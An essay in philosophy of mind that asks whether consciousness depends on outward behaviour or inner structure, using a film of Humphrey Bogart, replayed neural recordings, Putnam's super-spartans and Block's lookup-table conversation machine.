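# Does consciousness depend on outward behaviour or on inner structure? The film of Humphrey Bogart and recordings of the brain

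## The Bogart film and the idea of supervenience

Philosophers of mind disagree about what makes a system conscious. On some views, consciousness depends only on outward behaviour, so anything that talks, reacts and solves problems as a conscious person does is also conscious. On other views, it depends on inner structure, meaning the brain, the program or whatever else produces the behaviour. "Consciousness" here means phenomenal consciousness. A system is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be that system, just as there is something it is like to taste coffee or stub a toe. A system that has no experience is not conscious in this sense, however clever it is.

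A film of an actor is a simple case in which the appearance of a conscious person exists without the person. In *Casablanca* (1942), Humphrey Bogart listens to Ingrid Bergman, hesitates and answers her. When a cinema shows the film, a projector and loudspeakers reproduce his picture and voice. Bogart was conscious when he played the scene, but hardly anyone who watches the film thinks that the picture feels anything.

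The man in the comparison is Bogart, not the character he plays. He may well have been bored while playing someone in love, but the comparison only requires that he felt something.

Any filmed actor would serve as well as Bogart. Marchal (2015) gives a similar example in a thread on the Everything List, an online discussion group. Bruno Marchal devised the movie graph argument, a thought experiment in which the camera films the workings of an artificial brain instead of a face. He wrote that in ordinary films we see only a "zombie", the philosophers' term for something that seems conscious from the outside but has no experience. To check this, he suggested trying to talk to James Bond through the screen, or giving him the Turing test, in which a judge questions an unseen party to find out whether it is a machine. Bond will continue his scene whatever the judge types. This check goes beyond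 how the film looks and sounds, because it concerns how the picture would respond to a question that nobody asked during the shooting. So there is more than one way to describe what the film lacks, and choosing between them requires some vocabulary.

### What supervenience forbids and what it allows

A supervenes on B, its base, if there can be no difference in A without a difference in B. The philosopher Donald Davidson did much to establish the term in a 1970 passage, which is quoted in *Philosophical jargon* (frank, 2023), a post on The Philosophy Forum. Davidson offered two readings of the claim that the mental supervenes on the physical. The first is that two events that match in every physical respect must match in every mental respect. The second is that an object cannot change mentally without changing physically. The film example needs the first reading because it compares a man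 on a film set with a picture on a screen.

*The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (Standish, 2018) gives an everyday example of supervenience. Saying "hello" and saying "hi" move the air in different ways, so speech supervenes on the motion of air molecules. The dependence runs in only one direction. A small child and an opera singer move the air quite differently when they say "hello", so one word can correspond to many motions. Supervenience rules out the same motion being "hello" on one occasion and "hi" on another.

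The same pattern holds when an experience takes the place of the word:

| Two systems | Their experiences | Does supervenience allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Same base | Both taste coffee | Yes |
| Different bases | One tastes coffee, the other lemon | Yes |
| Different bases | Both taste coffee | Yes |
| Same base | One tastes coffee, the other lemon | No |
| Same base | One tastes coffee, the other has no experience | No |

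Let B(x) be the base of a system x and let E(x) be its experience, where "none" is one possible value of E. Consciousness supervenes on the base if, for every possible pair of systems x and y, B(x) = B(y) implies E(x) = E(y). The converse does not follow, so two systems with the same experience may or may not have the same base.

Under this definition, one pair of systems with the same base and different experiences is enough to refute a claim of supervenience. The claim covers every possible pair, so the counterexample only has to be possible, even if nobody has ever built it. This is why the debate relies so heavily on thought experiments. The last row of the table concerns Bogart. Suppose the proposed base is how a thing looks and sounds. Bogart at work and Bogart on the screen then have the same base. If the man had experiences and the picture has none, consciousness does not supervene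 on look and sound.

A claim about supervenience must also specify whose experience it concerns. Standish imagines a school class that includes Alice and Bob. Alice's consciousness supervenes on the class, because any change in her experience goes with a physical change somewhere in the room, mostly in her brain. But Standish denies that consciousness as such, with no owner specified, supervenes on the class, because Alice's and Bob's experiences are both present in the room, and we can switch our attention from hers to his without any physical change there. This difficulty seems fairly easy to avoid. We can name the owner, or treat all the experiences in the room as one large fact and ask whether that fact could differ while the room stayed the same. The warning still applies to the film, because a cinema audience is conscious, and the question is only whether any consciousness belongs to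 the film itself.

### Computationalism and multiple realisation

Computationalism is the view that running the right computation is sufficient for consciousness, whatever the hardware. Standish introduces it with a parable that he credits to Marchal. You have terminal brain cancer, and your doctor proposes to replace your brain with a computer running a program whose starting values come from the strengths of the connections between your neurons. Would you say yes, and expect to survive? If not, the doctor offers to emulate every atom of your brain, with its chemical and electrical properties. If you still refuse, the last offer is a quantum mechanical simulation of the elementary particles that make up those atoms. Anyone who says yes to any of these offers accepts computationalism. Someone who thinks the first program leaves out something important about neurons can therefore still be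 a computationalist, but would want a more detailed program.

The view implies multiple realisation, the possibility that the same experience occurs on many different bases. Programmers can write one program in several languages. The instructions that the machine executes, and the contents of its registers (the small stores that hold the values it is working on), will then differ drastically between versions. If each version implements the program correctly, the computationalist expects the same experience from all of them. The usual example compares neurons with silicon, but two computers would illustrate the point equally well.

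Multiple realisation does not by itself count against tying consciousness to physical things, as Quentin Anciaux pointed out in the thread in which Marchal was writing. Supervenience allows one experience to have many physical bases, which is the pattern in the third row of the table. A computationalist can therefore consistently hold that every difference in experience requires a physical difference. Anciaux thought that the problem for combining computationalism with supervenience came from the movie graph argument.

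Computationalism as defined above is only the claim that running the right computation is sufficient for experience. It does not imply that a film, or a recording of a brain, has no experience. A computationalist who wants that conclusion must also claim that the computation is necessary. Standish begins from a stronger formula, that our minds are computational processes and nothing else, but his account of what it means for consciousness to supervene on computation has the same gap. It requires two programs to yield the same experience if they would give the same results under all circumstances, but does not settle whether they must do so if they merely happen to pass through the same states on one occasion.

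### Four candidate bases

If consciousness supervenes on something about a system, the next step is to say on what. Four candidates matter for the film.

A system's **external visage** is the look, sound and movement it actually displays over a stretch of time. *Casablanca* copies Bogart's visage imperfectly, since the film is flat, black and white, and shot only from where the camera stood. A life-size moving model with a perfect voice would copy his visage more closely but add nothing else.

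A system's **behavioural dispositions** are what it would do under every possible input, including inputs it never receives. If Bergman had forgotten her line, Bogart would have waited, laughed or helped her out. Those responses were part of his dispositions even if she never forgot a line. The film has no such responses, and the scene continues as before if someone shouts at the screen.

The **state sequence of one run** is the ordered list of internal states that a system passes through on one occasion. For Bogart, it would include what each of his neurons did, moment by moment, during the scene. The film contains none of this, because a camera pointed at a man's face records light from his skin.

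The **whole internal structure** consists of all the parts inside the system, their states, and the causal connections between them, including parts that stay inactive throughout. For example, a connection in Bogart's brain that carried no signal during the scene is still part of his internal structure.

Dispositions and state sequences are easy to confuse because they usually occur together. Standish separates them with a small example. Program A applies the instruction "or" to two registers, x and y, and program B applies "and". "Or" gives true if at least one of the values is true, while "and" gives true only if both are. If x and y happen to hold the same value, both programs produce that value, and nobody could tell A from B by looking only at the resulting states. Had x been true and y false, however, A would have produced true and B false. The programs' actual results are the same,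 but they differ in a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if things had been different.

The reverse case is just as common. Two versions of one program, written in different languages, can give the same answer to every possible input while their registers pass through quite different states. So neither dispositions nor the state sequence determines the other. Dispositions also do not determine internal structure, since a machine that looked up its replies in an enormous table might in principle respond exactly as a person does.

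The state sequence differs from the whole structure in leaving out the inactive parts. Conscious Entities' *A New Light on Computation* (2012), a blog post, describes a thought experiment that removes these parts. A computer first runs a program that supposedly produces consciousness. Most programs contain conditional branches, instructions of the form "if this is so, do one thing, otherwise do another", and any given run leaves many of the alternatives unused. Someone then deletes every unused alternative and runs the program again on the same input. The computer passes through the same states as before, but its course is now fixed in advance, and the blogger expects readers to feel that the second run is "just a replay".

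The post also raises a reasonable doubt, in brackets, about whether the states really are the same. A computer keeps its program in memory, so deleting branches changes what the memory contains. The two runs match only if "state" covers the values the program is working on and excludes the stored instructions. A similar question arises for a brain, because a list of which neurons fired, and when, does not include the connections that were silent. Anyone who proposes that consciousness depends on the sequence of states has to decide what counts as part of a state, and the more they include, the closer the proposal comes to making consciousness depend on the whole structure.

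With these distinctions, we can say what a better recording than a film would add. Imagine a device that stores the activity of every neuron in Bogart's brain during one scene, and a second device that later puts a set of neurons, or artificial stand-ins for them, through exactly those states. This would be a replay, a process that steps through recorded states because the recording dictates them, not because each state produces the next. The replay copies the state sequence, and it can also copy the visage, because the recording includes the nerve signals that moved Bogart's face and throat, and the same signals could drive a suitable artificial body. It does not copy his dispositions, so if the Bergman in the replay forgot her line, the artificial Bogart would still respond as if she had spoken it.

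| Candidate base | Does a film copy it? | Does a perfect neural recording, replayed, copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| External visage | Yes | Yes |
| Behavioural dispositions | No | No |
| State sequence of one run | No | Yes |
| Whole internal structure | No | No |

The last "no" in the table holds even if the replay uses neurons with all their old connections in place, because those connections no longer carry the brain from one state to the next. A device imposes the states instead, and it is a new part with its own causal connections. Standish at first calls a played-back recording "physically indistinguishable" from the original computation, but he later allows for some additional machinery. The later, narrower statement is right, because the replay goes through the same sequence of states as the original but with an added device.

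In the 2015 thread, Marchal argued that a system needs the right relations between its states as well as the right states, so that it would respond in particular ways if its input changed. In his view, a film is only a series of descriptions of states, with no computation linking them. Bruce Kellett, replying later that day, accepted that a recording of a brain's activity lacks the information needed to build a brain that could keep working after the recording ends, but he did not think this mattered. He argued that if consciousness supervenes on the pattern of connections and firings that occurs during an experience, then reproducing the pattern reproduces the experience, even though the replay could not have handled a different input.

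Kellett and Marchal disagree about the supervenience base, the physical facts that fix an experience, and not about what the replay would do. Kellett's position is a form of activity supervenience, the view that the physical activity during an experience fixes the experience, so inactive parts make no difference. Standish builds the same choice into his definition of physical supervenience, which requires any two machines that pass through the same states to have the same experience. A materialist need not accept that definition. If the base is the whole internal structure, including inactive connections, then the replay and Bogart have different bases, and all consciousness can be physical without the replay having to feel what Bogart felt.

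## Why a film of a person is judged not to be conscious

People who agree that the film of Bogart feels nothing may have different reasons for thinking so. There are at least five, and in the cinema nobody has to choose between them, because they all support the same verdict:

- The film lacks the inner states that Bogart had.
- The film cannot respond to anything new.
- No frame of the film causes the next one, because the reel causes them all.
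- The film represents a person and is not one.
- The film consists of the wrong material.

A recording of every neuron in Bogart's brain removes some of these differences between the film and the man but not others. Whether we should also deny that this recording is conscious therefore depends on which difference was our reason for denying that the film is.

### Inner states, and what an actor's face leaves open

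The camera recorded Bogart's brain activity only through its effects on his face. Someone might reply that a face reveals a lot about the brain, and acting is a good test of how much.

In one scene of *Casablanca*, Bogart's character Rick sits drinking late at night after the woman who left him in Paris has walked into his bar. The face on the screen shows Rick's grief. But Rick does not exist, and Bogart may have felt something quite different. Perhaps he was remembering a loss of his own, waiting for his cue, or thinking about dinner. Suppose the director shot the scene three times, with Bogart in a different one of these states each time, and Bogart acted well enough to look and sound exactly the same in all three. Nobody could tell from the film which state he had been in. Real actors probably never match two takes exactly, but the argument only requires that this be possible. If it is,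 how a person looks and sounds does not determine what he feels.

Bogart was conscious in all three takes, so the example shows only that outward appearance does not determine what someone feels. It does not show that someone could look the same and feel nothing. But it does explain why a film lacks the actor's inner states, because the film copies only his appearance, which does not determine those states.

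The claim that the film lacks "the inner states" also needs care, because a conscious being need not have human inner states. In *The Weirdness of the World*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines "supersquids", intelligent aliens whose brains are spread across a thousand tentacles and whose nerves carry light instead of electrochemical signals. They write about their emotions and dreams, and one of them speaks English as well as a native speaker. No supersquid has ever been in any of Bogart's neural states, but Schwitzgebel argues that a materialist should accept that supersquids are conscious. The film must therefore lack any states that do for it what neural states did for Bogart.

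Unlike the film, a replayed recording of every neuron goes through the same states that Bogart went through. A critic might object that a list of firings omits the brain's chemistry, but engineers could record that too, along with any other state the critic names. This reason for judging the film not to be conscious therefore doesn't apply to a sufficiently detailed recording of the brain.

### Responses and causes

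Besides the test of talking to James Bond, Marchal gave a more personal illustration of the film's failure to respond in *The MGA revisited*, the Everything List thread that LizR (2015) started about his movie graph argument. In it, a doctor offers you a recording of your future experience, supplied by an alien time traveller, in place of a new brain or a computer. Marchal guessed that you would refuse. Because it comes from a time traveller, the recording could contain your answer, at the right moment, to every question anyone will ever ask you, so no test that anyone actually carried out would expose it. It would be unable to respond only in the sense that it would have failed if someone had asked something else.

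Dreams are a counterexample to a crude version of this reason. A man who dreams of falling does not answer when you ask him the time, but he is having an experience. Standish points out, however, that a dreaming brain still has random signals of its own to process, such as noise at the synapses (the junctions between neurons). The dream might have gone differently with different noise, and a hard shake would wake the dreamer. He can therefore still respond to changes in the signals his brain receives, which the film never could.

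Suppose a surgeon fits a man with a device that holds a correct list of what each of his neurons will do over the next minute. The device would force back any neuron that departed from the list, but none does, so it never acts. During that minute the man cannot respond to anything new, but it is hard to believe that an idle device has removed his experience. Anyone who thinks that the film is not conscious *because* it cannot respond must either accept that the device has done so or find another difference between the man and the film.

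Responding is not enough for consciousness either. Luke Muehlhauser, whose work for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy examined which beings are conscious, describes a video game character that makes plans, ducks when the player shoots at it and cries out when hit. The character responds to new events, yet most players presumably doubt that it feels the bullet.

Brent, who posted as "meekerdb" in the thread that LizR started, argued that being conscious requires being conscious *of* something, and that thoughts have meaning only through an external world and possible action in it. A replay would then have no experience in our world because it does not interact with it. He allowed that a recording might contain conscious beings if it covered a whole world for them to act in. His argument would therefore count against a recording of one brain, but it would not rule out consciousness in recordings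 in general.

A replay of Bogart's neurons is as unresponsive as the film, so this reason for judging the film not to be conscious applies to the replay too. It is a good reason only if capacities that a system never uses can affect what it feels, and philosophers disagree about whether they can.

One difference between the man with the idle device and the film is that his neurons still drive one another. While Bogart played his scene, the state of his brain at one moment helped to produce its state at the next. The frames on the screen don't affect one another, because each comes from light shining through its own piece of the strip. Blacking out frame 1,000 would leave frame 1,001 unchanged, whereas silencing Bogart's brain for a twenty-fourth of a second would almost certainly have changed its next state.

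The film's inability to respond to speech is a separate reason for judging it not conscious, as an old-fashioned clockwork figure shows. Each position of the figure's gears causes the next, so it has the causal chain that the film lacks, but nobody can change its performance by speaking to it.

The best counterexample to the causal reason is Nicolas Malebranche's seventeenth-century view that created things have no causal power of their own and that God directly produces every event. If he was right, no state of Bogart's brain ever caused another, but Bogart would still have been conscious. People can be more certain that they have experiences than that any theory of causation is true. So consciousness may not require one brain state to cause the next.

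A defender can reply that Malebranche's God follows general laws. If Bogart's brain had been in a different state, God would have produced a different next state, whereas the film's next frame would be the same whatever the current frame showed. This reply is reasonable, but it changes the requirement to one that later states *depend* on earlier ones, by whatever mechanism. That is close to requiring that the system would have behaved differently in different circumstances.

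A replay of recorded brain states does not meet the requirement that each state cause the next, even when living neurons carry it out. If the playback device skips one recorded state, the next still arrives on schedule. The causal reason for judging that a film of Bogart's face is not conscious therefore also applies to a replay of neural activity.

### Pictures of things and instances of things

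For Marchal, believing that a recording is conscious is as absurd as believing that a glass really breaks when Donald Duck hits it with a ball in a cartoon. The cartoon only represents a broken glass. Likewise, the film represents a man who feels something, but this does not mean that anything in the cinema feels what he felt. The same is true of names. One of Muehlhauser's test cases is a short program that only increases a variable called "my_pain" repeatedly. The name refers to pain, but a programmer could change it to "my_score" without changing what the program does.

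The fact that something represents a person does not imply that it is not a person, because some representations are also instances of what they represent. A drawing of a triangle is a triangle, and a photograph of a photograph is a photograph. Bogart himself is perhaps the best counterexample, since he represented a person, Rick, and was a person. We therefore need to know whether consciousness is more like a triangle or more like a broken glass, since a picture of a broken glass is not a broken glass.

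The film reproduces only the look and sound of a man, and few people think that these are enough for consciousness. Whether replaying a recording of every neuron would produce experience depends on what experience requires. If experience depends only on the pattern of neural activity, as Kellett thought, then a replay that reproduces the pattern is another instance of the experience, just as a copied triangle is another triangle. If experience requires a computation, the answer depends on whether the replay computes anything or merely describes an earlier computation.

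Brent and Marchal disagreed about a simpler version of this question. Brent wrote that a program's execution written out on paper is as much a calculation as transistors switching. Marchal replied, "Not at all." He said the written record can convince people that a computation exists but is not itself a computation. Their disagreement shows why the verdict on the neural recording has to be "disputed". We cannot call the recording a mere picture of consciousness until we have answered the original question of what consciousness depends on.

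### The wrong material

The last reason is that films consist of celluloid and light, while conscious beings consist of living tissue. The supersquids challenge the view that the tissue must be human, but they are still alive. Terren Suydam offered a more extreme case in the thread that LizR began. Engineers can build a general-purpose computer from mechanical switches and rolling ping-pong balls, and in principle it could simulate a human brain, although it would be enormous and extremely slow. Suydam found it mind-bending that consciousness might depend on such a thing. Stathis Papaioannou answered that this was no more absurd than a mind made of little bags of water, which is what cells are.

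The ping-pong machine is a counterexample only for those who already accept computationalism. People who think consciousness depends on something biological will say the machine feels nothing. But even they cannot think that the right material is enough. If someone showed *Casablanca* on a screen whose pixels were living nerve cells that glowed when they fired, the picture would consist of nervous tissue, but we would still have no reason to think that Bogart's feelings had returned.

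A recording of every neuron that runs on computer chips is also made of the wrong material for consciousness, if there is such a thing, so this reason also applies to it. It would not apply to a replay that used living neurons.

| Reason for denying that the film is conscious | Best counterexample | Does the reason apply to a replayed recording of every neuron? |
|---|---|---|
| It lacks the inner states | Supersquids, who have none of our neural states | No, because the replay goes through the recorded states |
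| It cannot respond to anything new | The man whose device would block any change but never acts | Yes |
| No state causes the next | Malebranche's world, where God produces every state | Yes |
| It represents a person and is not one | Bogart, who represented a person and was one | Disputed |
| It consists of the wrong material | The ping-pong computer, for those who accept computationalism | Yes, unless the replay uses living neurons |

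A "yes" in the last column means only that the recording has the same defect as the film, not that the defect rules out consciousness. Someone who denies that the film is conscious only because it lacks Bogart's inner states has no grounds for denying that the replay is conscious. Someone who relies instead on responses or causes can treat the two recordings alike, but has to answer the counterexamples.

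### How much more a neural recording contains

A neural recording would also contain far more information than a film, and it is tempting to think that this is the real difference. The size of the gap is easy to estimate. Take a black-and-white film with 24 frames a second, 2 million pixels in each frame and 8 bits for the brightness of each pixel, and ignore the sound:

24 × 2,000,000 × 8 ≈ 3.8 × 10^8 bits a second

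For the brain, take the common estimate of 86 billion neurons, and record one bit per neuron per millisecond to mark whether it fired:

86,000,000,000 × 1,000 ≈ 8.6 × 10^13 bits a second

One second of the neural recording takes about 220,000 times as many bits as one second of film, or as many as about 62 hours of film. One bit per millisecond is still a very crude summary of a neuron. Schwitzgebel compares the number of neurons in a head to the number of stars in the galaxy, and thinks each neuron is arguably more complex in structure than any lifeless star system.

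The figures help to explain why a person's face does not determine what they feel. A record of *n* bits can distinguish 2^*n* possibilities, so if every combination of firings could occur, an average second of film would be compatible with about 2^(8.6 × 10^13 − 3.8 × 10^8) different neural histories. Subtracting the film's bits barely changes the exponent. Real brains can produce only a small part of these combinations, and many differences in firing probably make no difference to experience, so this is not a count of possible feelings, but it leaves plenty of room for several feelings to accompany the same face.

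The number of bits in a recording does not settle whether it is conscious. Some 220,000 cameras pointed at Bogart's face would produce bits at the same rate as the neural recording without capturing a single neuron, and a long enough list of coin tosses would contain just as many bits. A bit count measures how many possibilities a record can distinguish, whatever they are, and it is the same whether each state caused the next or all of them were played from a reel. Extra detail therefore addresses only the objection that a film leaves out inner states, and only if the detail is about those states; a recording a thousand times larger still could not answer a question.

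### How far to trust the intuition

The discussion so far has given reasons for the intuition that the film is not conscious. But people usually judge whether something has a mind without reasoning about it, and psychologists have studied what influences these judgments. Most of this research concerns robots or people in pictures, and none of the experiments below asked whether a film is conscious.

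In *The Medusa effect reveals levels of mind perception in pictures*, Will, Merritt and colleagues (2021) asked participants to compare people on "Experience", which they explained as the ability to feel. 84% chose a live person over a person in a photograph. The researchers also used photographs that contained a second picture, such as one of a woman holding up a portrait. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants rated the person in the photograph 6.98 for Experience on average, and the person in the picture within it 6.55. In *The Medusa effect*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2024) repeated two of the experiments in Japan with 1,387 participants and found a larger gap, 6.33 against 5.55.

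Participants were asked about the person shown, so the result doesn't mean that people think photographs have feelings. But this makes it more worrying as evidence about our judgement. Photographing a woman's portrait doesn't make her less able to feel, yet it seems to have changed participants' judgements of how much she can feel. Will and colleagues also ran comparisons in which the same individuals appeared at both levels and the images were the same size. In one, the difference in Experience was too small to be statistically significant, but in a larger one it was clear.

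A related experiment suggests that the possibility of a response influences these judgements. *The medium modulates the medusa effect* (Edwards, Jenkins and colleagues, 2024) tested 64 students with printed and digital photographs in which the second person appeared either in a picture frame or on a screen. For a person on a screen inside a digital photograph, the drop in Experience almost disappeared. In informal conversations after the experiment, several participants explained that they could still interact with such a person, as in a video call, although they were looking at a still image. Because it comes from informal conversations, this explanation is tentative. If it is right, people respond to the appearance of being able to interact, which a good enough recording could also have.

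People's judgements about machines also change for reasons that seem irrelevant. In both experiments of *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, participants attributed a greater capacity for pain to a robot if someone had harmed it. Harming a robot cannot give it a capacity it lacked, although seeing the harm may prompt people to think about pain.

Some evidence points the other way. *Pre-exposure to Ambiguous Faces Modulates Top-Down Control of Attentional Orienting* reviews experiments in which people followed a robot's gaze more strongly when they believed that a human controlled it than when they believed that a program did. Beliefs about what is behind a face can therefore change how people react to it. This presumably happens in the cinema, where the audience knows how films work. That knowledge should make us more confident in our judgements about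 films than in those about devices whose workings we can barely picture.

A rating for "Experience" may partly reflect a general impression of how much mind something has, rather than a separate judgement about whether it feels anything. *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception* (Tzelios, Williams and colleagues, 2022) reports four studies in which a single dimension best fit people's judgements of minds.

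Muehlhauser warns that our judgements about what is conscious are probably affected by factors we would reject if we noticed them, such as a human-like face. He describes a video of a crab tearing off its own claw. The crab looked "nonchalant" to him, which at first suggested that it was not conscious, but he then thought a crab in agony might look like that. The same bias could affect our judgement of a neural recording in either direction. A recording played on a rack of equipment has no face and would get little sympathy. If the same signals drove a lifelike model of Bogart, the model would probably get much more, although the replayed brain states would be identical.

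It may also matter whether we can see how a thing works. Suydam suggested that the parts of brains and computers are too small for us to see them working, whereas we can watch the parts of the ping-pong machine move and find it hard to connect them with experience. When a philosopher describes a replay device step by step, its workings are exposed in the same way. Schwitzgebel jokes about a minority of supersquid philosophers who point to our primitive chemical nerves and doubt that humans are conscious. He thinks that neither common sense, nor current science, nor armchair philosophy is entirely trustworthy on the most basic questions about consciousness.

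These doubts barely weaken the judgment that the film is not conscious. All five reasons apply to the film, so the judgment would stand even if several of them were wrong. The case against consciousness in the neural recording is less secure, because the most obvious reason no longer applies, another is disputed, and the remaining three all face serious counterexamples.

Kellett made a similar complaint in the 2015 thread. When Marchal called it absurd that a recording could be conscious, Kellett called this an "argument from incredulity", because finding a conclusion absurd is a fact about the person who finds it so. Standish, in the same discussion, had no opinion on whether a recording could be conscious. He thought the movie graph argument had a serious flaw because it needed conscious recordings to be absurd.

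## Whether behaviour fixes consciousness

The claim that behaviour fixes consciousness has two versions. On the stronger version, consciousness supervenes on displayed behaviour, so any two systems that look, sound and move alike over some period have the same experience during it. On the weaker version, consciousness supervenes on behavioural dispositions, so any two systems that would respond alike to every possible input have the same experience.

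If the film of Bogart feels nothing, the bolder version is false, because the film displays the same behaviour Bogart did. But the film doesn't refute the cautious version, which says that dispositions fix consciousness. The film gives the right response only if everyone else says exactly what they said on the set, so it matches Bogart's dispositions for one course of events and almost no others. Someone who accepts the cautious version therefore has no reason to believe that the film feels what Bogart felt.

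Philosophers who tied the mind to behaviour usually meant dispositions to behave, since a woman who sits still and says nothing may be thinking hard. To refute them, we need two systems with the same dispositions but different experiences.

### The case for behaviourism, and Putnam's super-spartans

Logical behaviourism is the doctrine that we could translate all talk about mental events into talk about actual and potential behaviour. Hilary Putnam's *Brains and Behavior* (1965) traces it to the Vienna positivists, a group of philosophers who around 1930 borrowed an idea from mathematical logic. Whitehead and Russell had defined each whole number as a set of sets. The number two, for example, was the set of all pairs, so talk about numbers was really talk about sets. The positivists hoped to treat pains in the same way, as nothing more than patterns of behaviour.

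Behaviourism had several attractions. It avoided dualism, the view that the mind is a separate non-physical thing, without identifying pain with a brain process. This was an advantage because people understood the word "pain" long before anyone had heard of neurons. Behaviourism also fitted the way we learn the word, since a teacher cannot point to a pain as she can to a red object, only to someone who is wincing or crying. And if two people would behave alike in every possible situation, it is hard to see how anyone could check whether only one of them was in pain. Behaviourists tended to conclude that such a difference made no sense.

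Nobody ever produced the translation, and by the time Putnam was writing, defenders claimed only that some statements about behaviour follow from the meaning of "pain", for example that people in pain normally wince or say "ouch". Putnam replied by comparing pain to diseases such as polio. When scientists discovered the virus that causes polio, doctors said that some patients with all the symptoms had never had the disease. He argued that this did not change the meaning of the word, because "polio" had always meant whatever normally caused the symptoms. Pain is likewise the normal cause of wincing and groaning, and a cause can occur without its usual effects.

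Putnam then described a community of "super-spartans". The adults feel pain as we do and dislike it, but for ideological reasons they have trained themselves never to wince, scream or sweat. They mention their agony only in a pleasant, even voice. Since a behaviourist might object that the children presumably still cry, Putnam supposed that after millions of years the children are born speaking the language and sharing the adults' beliefs, and suppress their reactions from birth. In the last version, the "X-worlders" have also stopped talking about pain and pretend not to know the word. An X-worlder may be thinking that he will scream if the pain goes on for another minute, but nothing he says or does reveals it.

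If two X-worlders would behave alike in every circumstance, but only one has a toothache, they have the same dispositions but different experiences, so dispositions do not fix experience. A behaviourist could look for a remaining difference in their dispositions. Perhaps the one with the toothache would scream after another minute, or take a painkiller if he thought nobody could find out. To rule out such differences, Putnam must suppose that their self-control is perfect. He is entitled to, because a counterexample to supervenience only has to be possible, although perfect self-control is harder to imagine than ordinary stoicism.

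Putnam also answered the complaint that nobody could ever test whether X-worlders feel pain. Suppose that human brains give off "V-waves", which scientists can decode into English sentences that match what people are thinking. If the V-waves from X-worlders' brains decode into complaints about pain, the best explanation is that they are in pain, since waves that decode into coherent English could hardly arise by chance. Scientists might later overturn this conclusion by finding "W-waves", which come only from X-worlders and decode into gloating about having fooled the humans with the V-waves. But the V-waves would still be evidence of pain, even though later findings could overturn it. A behaviourist who rejects such evidence would have to reject much of astronomy too, because nobody has heated cadmium on the sun to check that it produces the same spectral lines there as on earth.

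The super-spartans do less damage to behaviourism than they first seem to. Both X-worlders are conscious, so the example concerns *which* experience someone has and not whether there is any. Behaviourists can also retreat from dispositions to capacities. A disposition is, roughly, a set of conditionals of this form:

if input *i* occurs, the system produces output *o*

A capacity adds a condition about the system's own state:

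if the system is in internal state *s* and input *i* occurs, it produces output *o*

An X-worlder with a toothache would groan if he gave up his ideology, and one without a toothache would not, so their capacities differ even though their dispositions are the same. To draw this distinction, behaviourists have to mention internal states, but they could describe those states in purely physical terms.

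### Block's lookup-table machine

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that he designed to defeat the capacity version as well. He wanted to know whether anything with the capacity to give sensible replies to every possible series of remarks must be intelligent. It seems that it must, since how could something stupid pretend perfectly to be clever? Block's answer was that it could store the replies. The machine works like this:

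1. Fix the length of the conversation at an hour, with both parties typing. Two people can type only a finite number of different strings of letters in an hour, so there is a finite number of possible conversations.
2. A very large team of programmers lists every conversation in which one party's contributions are all sensible. To make the replies convincing, they imagine a definite person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, and write down what she might say.
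3. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B.
4. The interrogator types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence. It carries on in this way until the hour is over.

The machine's reply makes sense whatever the interrogator types, because a programmer has already considered that exact conversation. But the machine only compares strings of letters and copies one out, so in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

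Block also describes a more economical version that stores a tree instead of a list. Each thing the interrogator might type leads to one stored reply, each reply leads to everything the interrogator might type next, and so on. If there are *m* sensible inputs at each of *n* turns, the tree contains *m*^*n* complete paths. With a million inputs at each of 20 turns, that is

(10^6)^20 = 10^120 paths

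The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so every atom would have to store about 10^40 paths. Block's own figure for the list is far larger, at 10^1500 strings. He assumes that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. The tree would be smaller, because the machine needs only one reply to each input and half of the sentences are its own, but on the same assumptions it would still have 10^750 paths.

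A film of a conversation is a single path through such a tree. Block's machine is in effect an archive of every clip that could be needed, with a device that selects the next one. Such an archive would pass the test Marchal set for James Bond, since Bond would answer whatever we asked him, even though someone had prepared every word in advance.

The machine could do more than type. Block imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. At a given resolution there are finitely many such pictures, and so finitely many sequences of them in a given time. He thinks the signals from human senses could also be rounded off finely enough that our behaviour would not change. Programmers could then in principle store a bodily movement for every possible sequence of sensory signals. A robot Bogart built this way would wait, laugh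 or help if Bergman forgot her line, and would run for the door if the studio caught fire.

### From intelligence to consciousness

Block's conclusion is about intelligence, by which he means the possession of thought or reason, and not about consciousness. A being may have one without the other. A newborn baby can presumably feel pain without doing much reasoning, so the argument needs another step to show that a machine that cannot think also feels nothing.

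One way to supply it is to apply Block's reasoning to experience directly. Suppose the machine types that its tooth has been aching all morning. It types this because a programmer decided that Aunt Bertha might say it. Inside the machine, the only difference between this conversation and one about the weather is the search's position in the tree. If that process is too simple to count as thinking about a toothache, it also seems too simple to count as having one.

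This step relies on an intuition that some people would resist. A panpsychist, who thinks that even very simple things have some kind of experience, might say that the machine feels something. But the argument requires only that the machine's experience differ from Aunt Bertha's in some way, because supervenience on dispositions implies that a machine with her dispositions has the same experiences she does, including her toothache.

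The comparison also requires the machine to have exactly Aunt Bertha's dispositions, and Block concedes that sensible replies alone do not guarantee this. He therefore has the programmers use a theory of her psychology or physiology to work out exactly what she would say. The machine would then give every response she would give but, if the intuition is right, would not feel what she feels. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block calls the fault of ascribing mental properties to things that lack them "liberalism", and a theory that ascribed a toothache to this machine would be a clear example.

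A computationalist can accept all of this. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the function a system computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs, from the method it uses. Bubble sort and merge sort, for example, put any list in the same order by different steps. Consciousness might depend on the method as well as the function. If so, Block's machine computes the same function as Aunt Bertha's brain but by the wrong method, and it is not a counterexample to computationalism.

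### Replies to Block

Block argues that the machine refutes behaviourism if it is logically possible, even if nobody could build it, because behaviourists were making a claim about the concept of intelligence. He adds that physics may not rule the machine out. If matter in some region of space is infinitely divisible, there need be no limit to how much information would fit into a head-sized volume. A simpler machine might also match real people, who get bored, misread questions and talk about themselves. It could use a restricted vocabulary, such as the 850 words of Basic English, or combine a smaller tree of stored conversations with conversational tricks.

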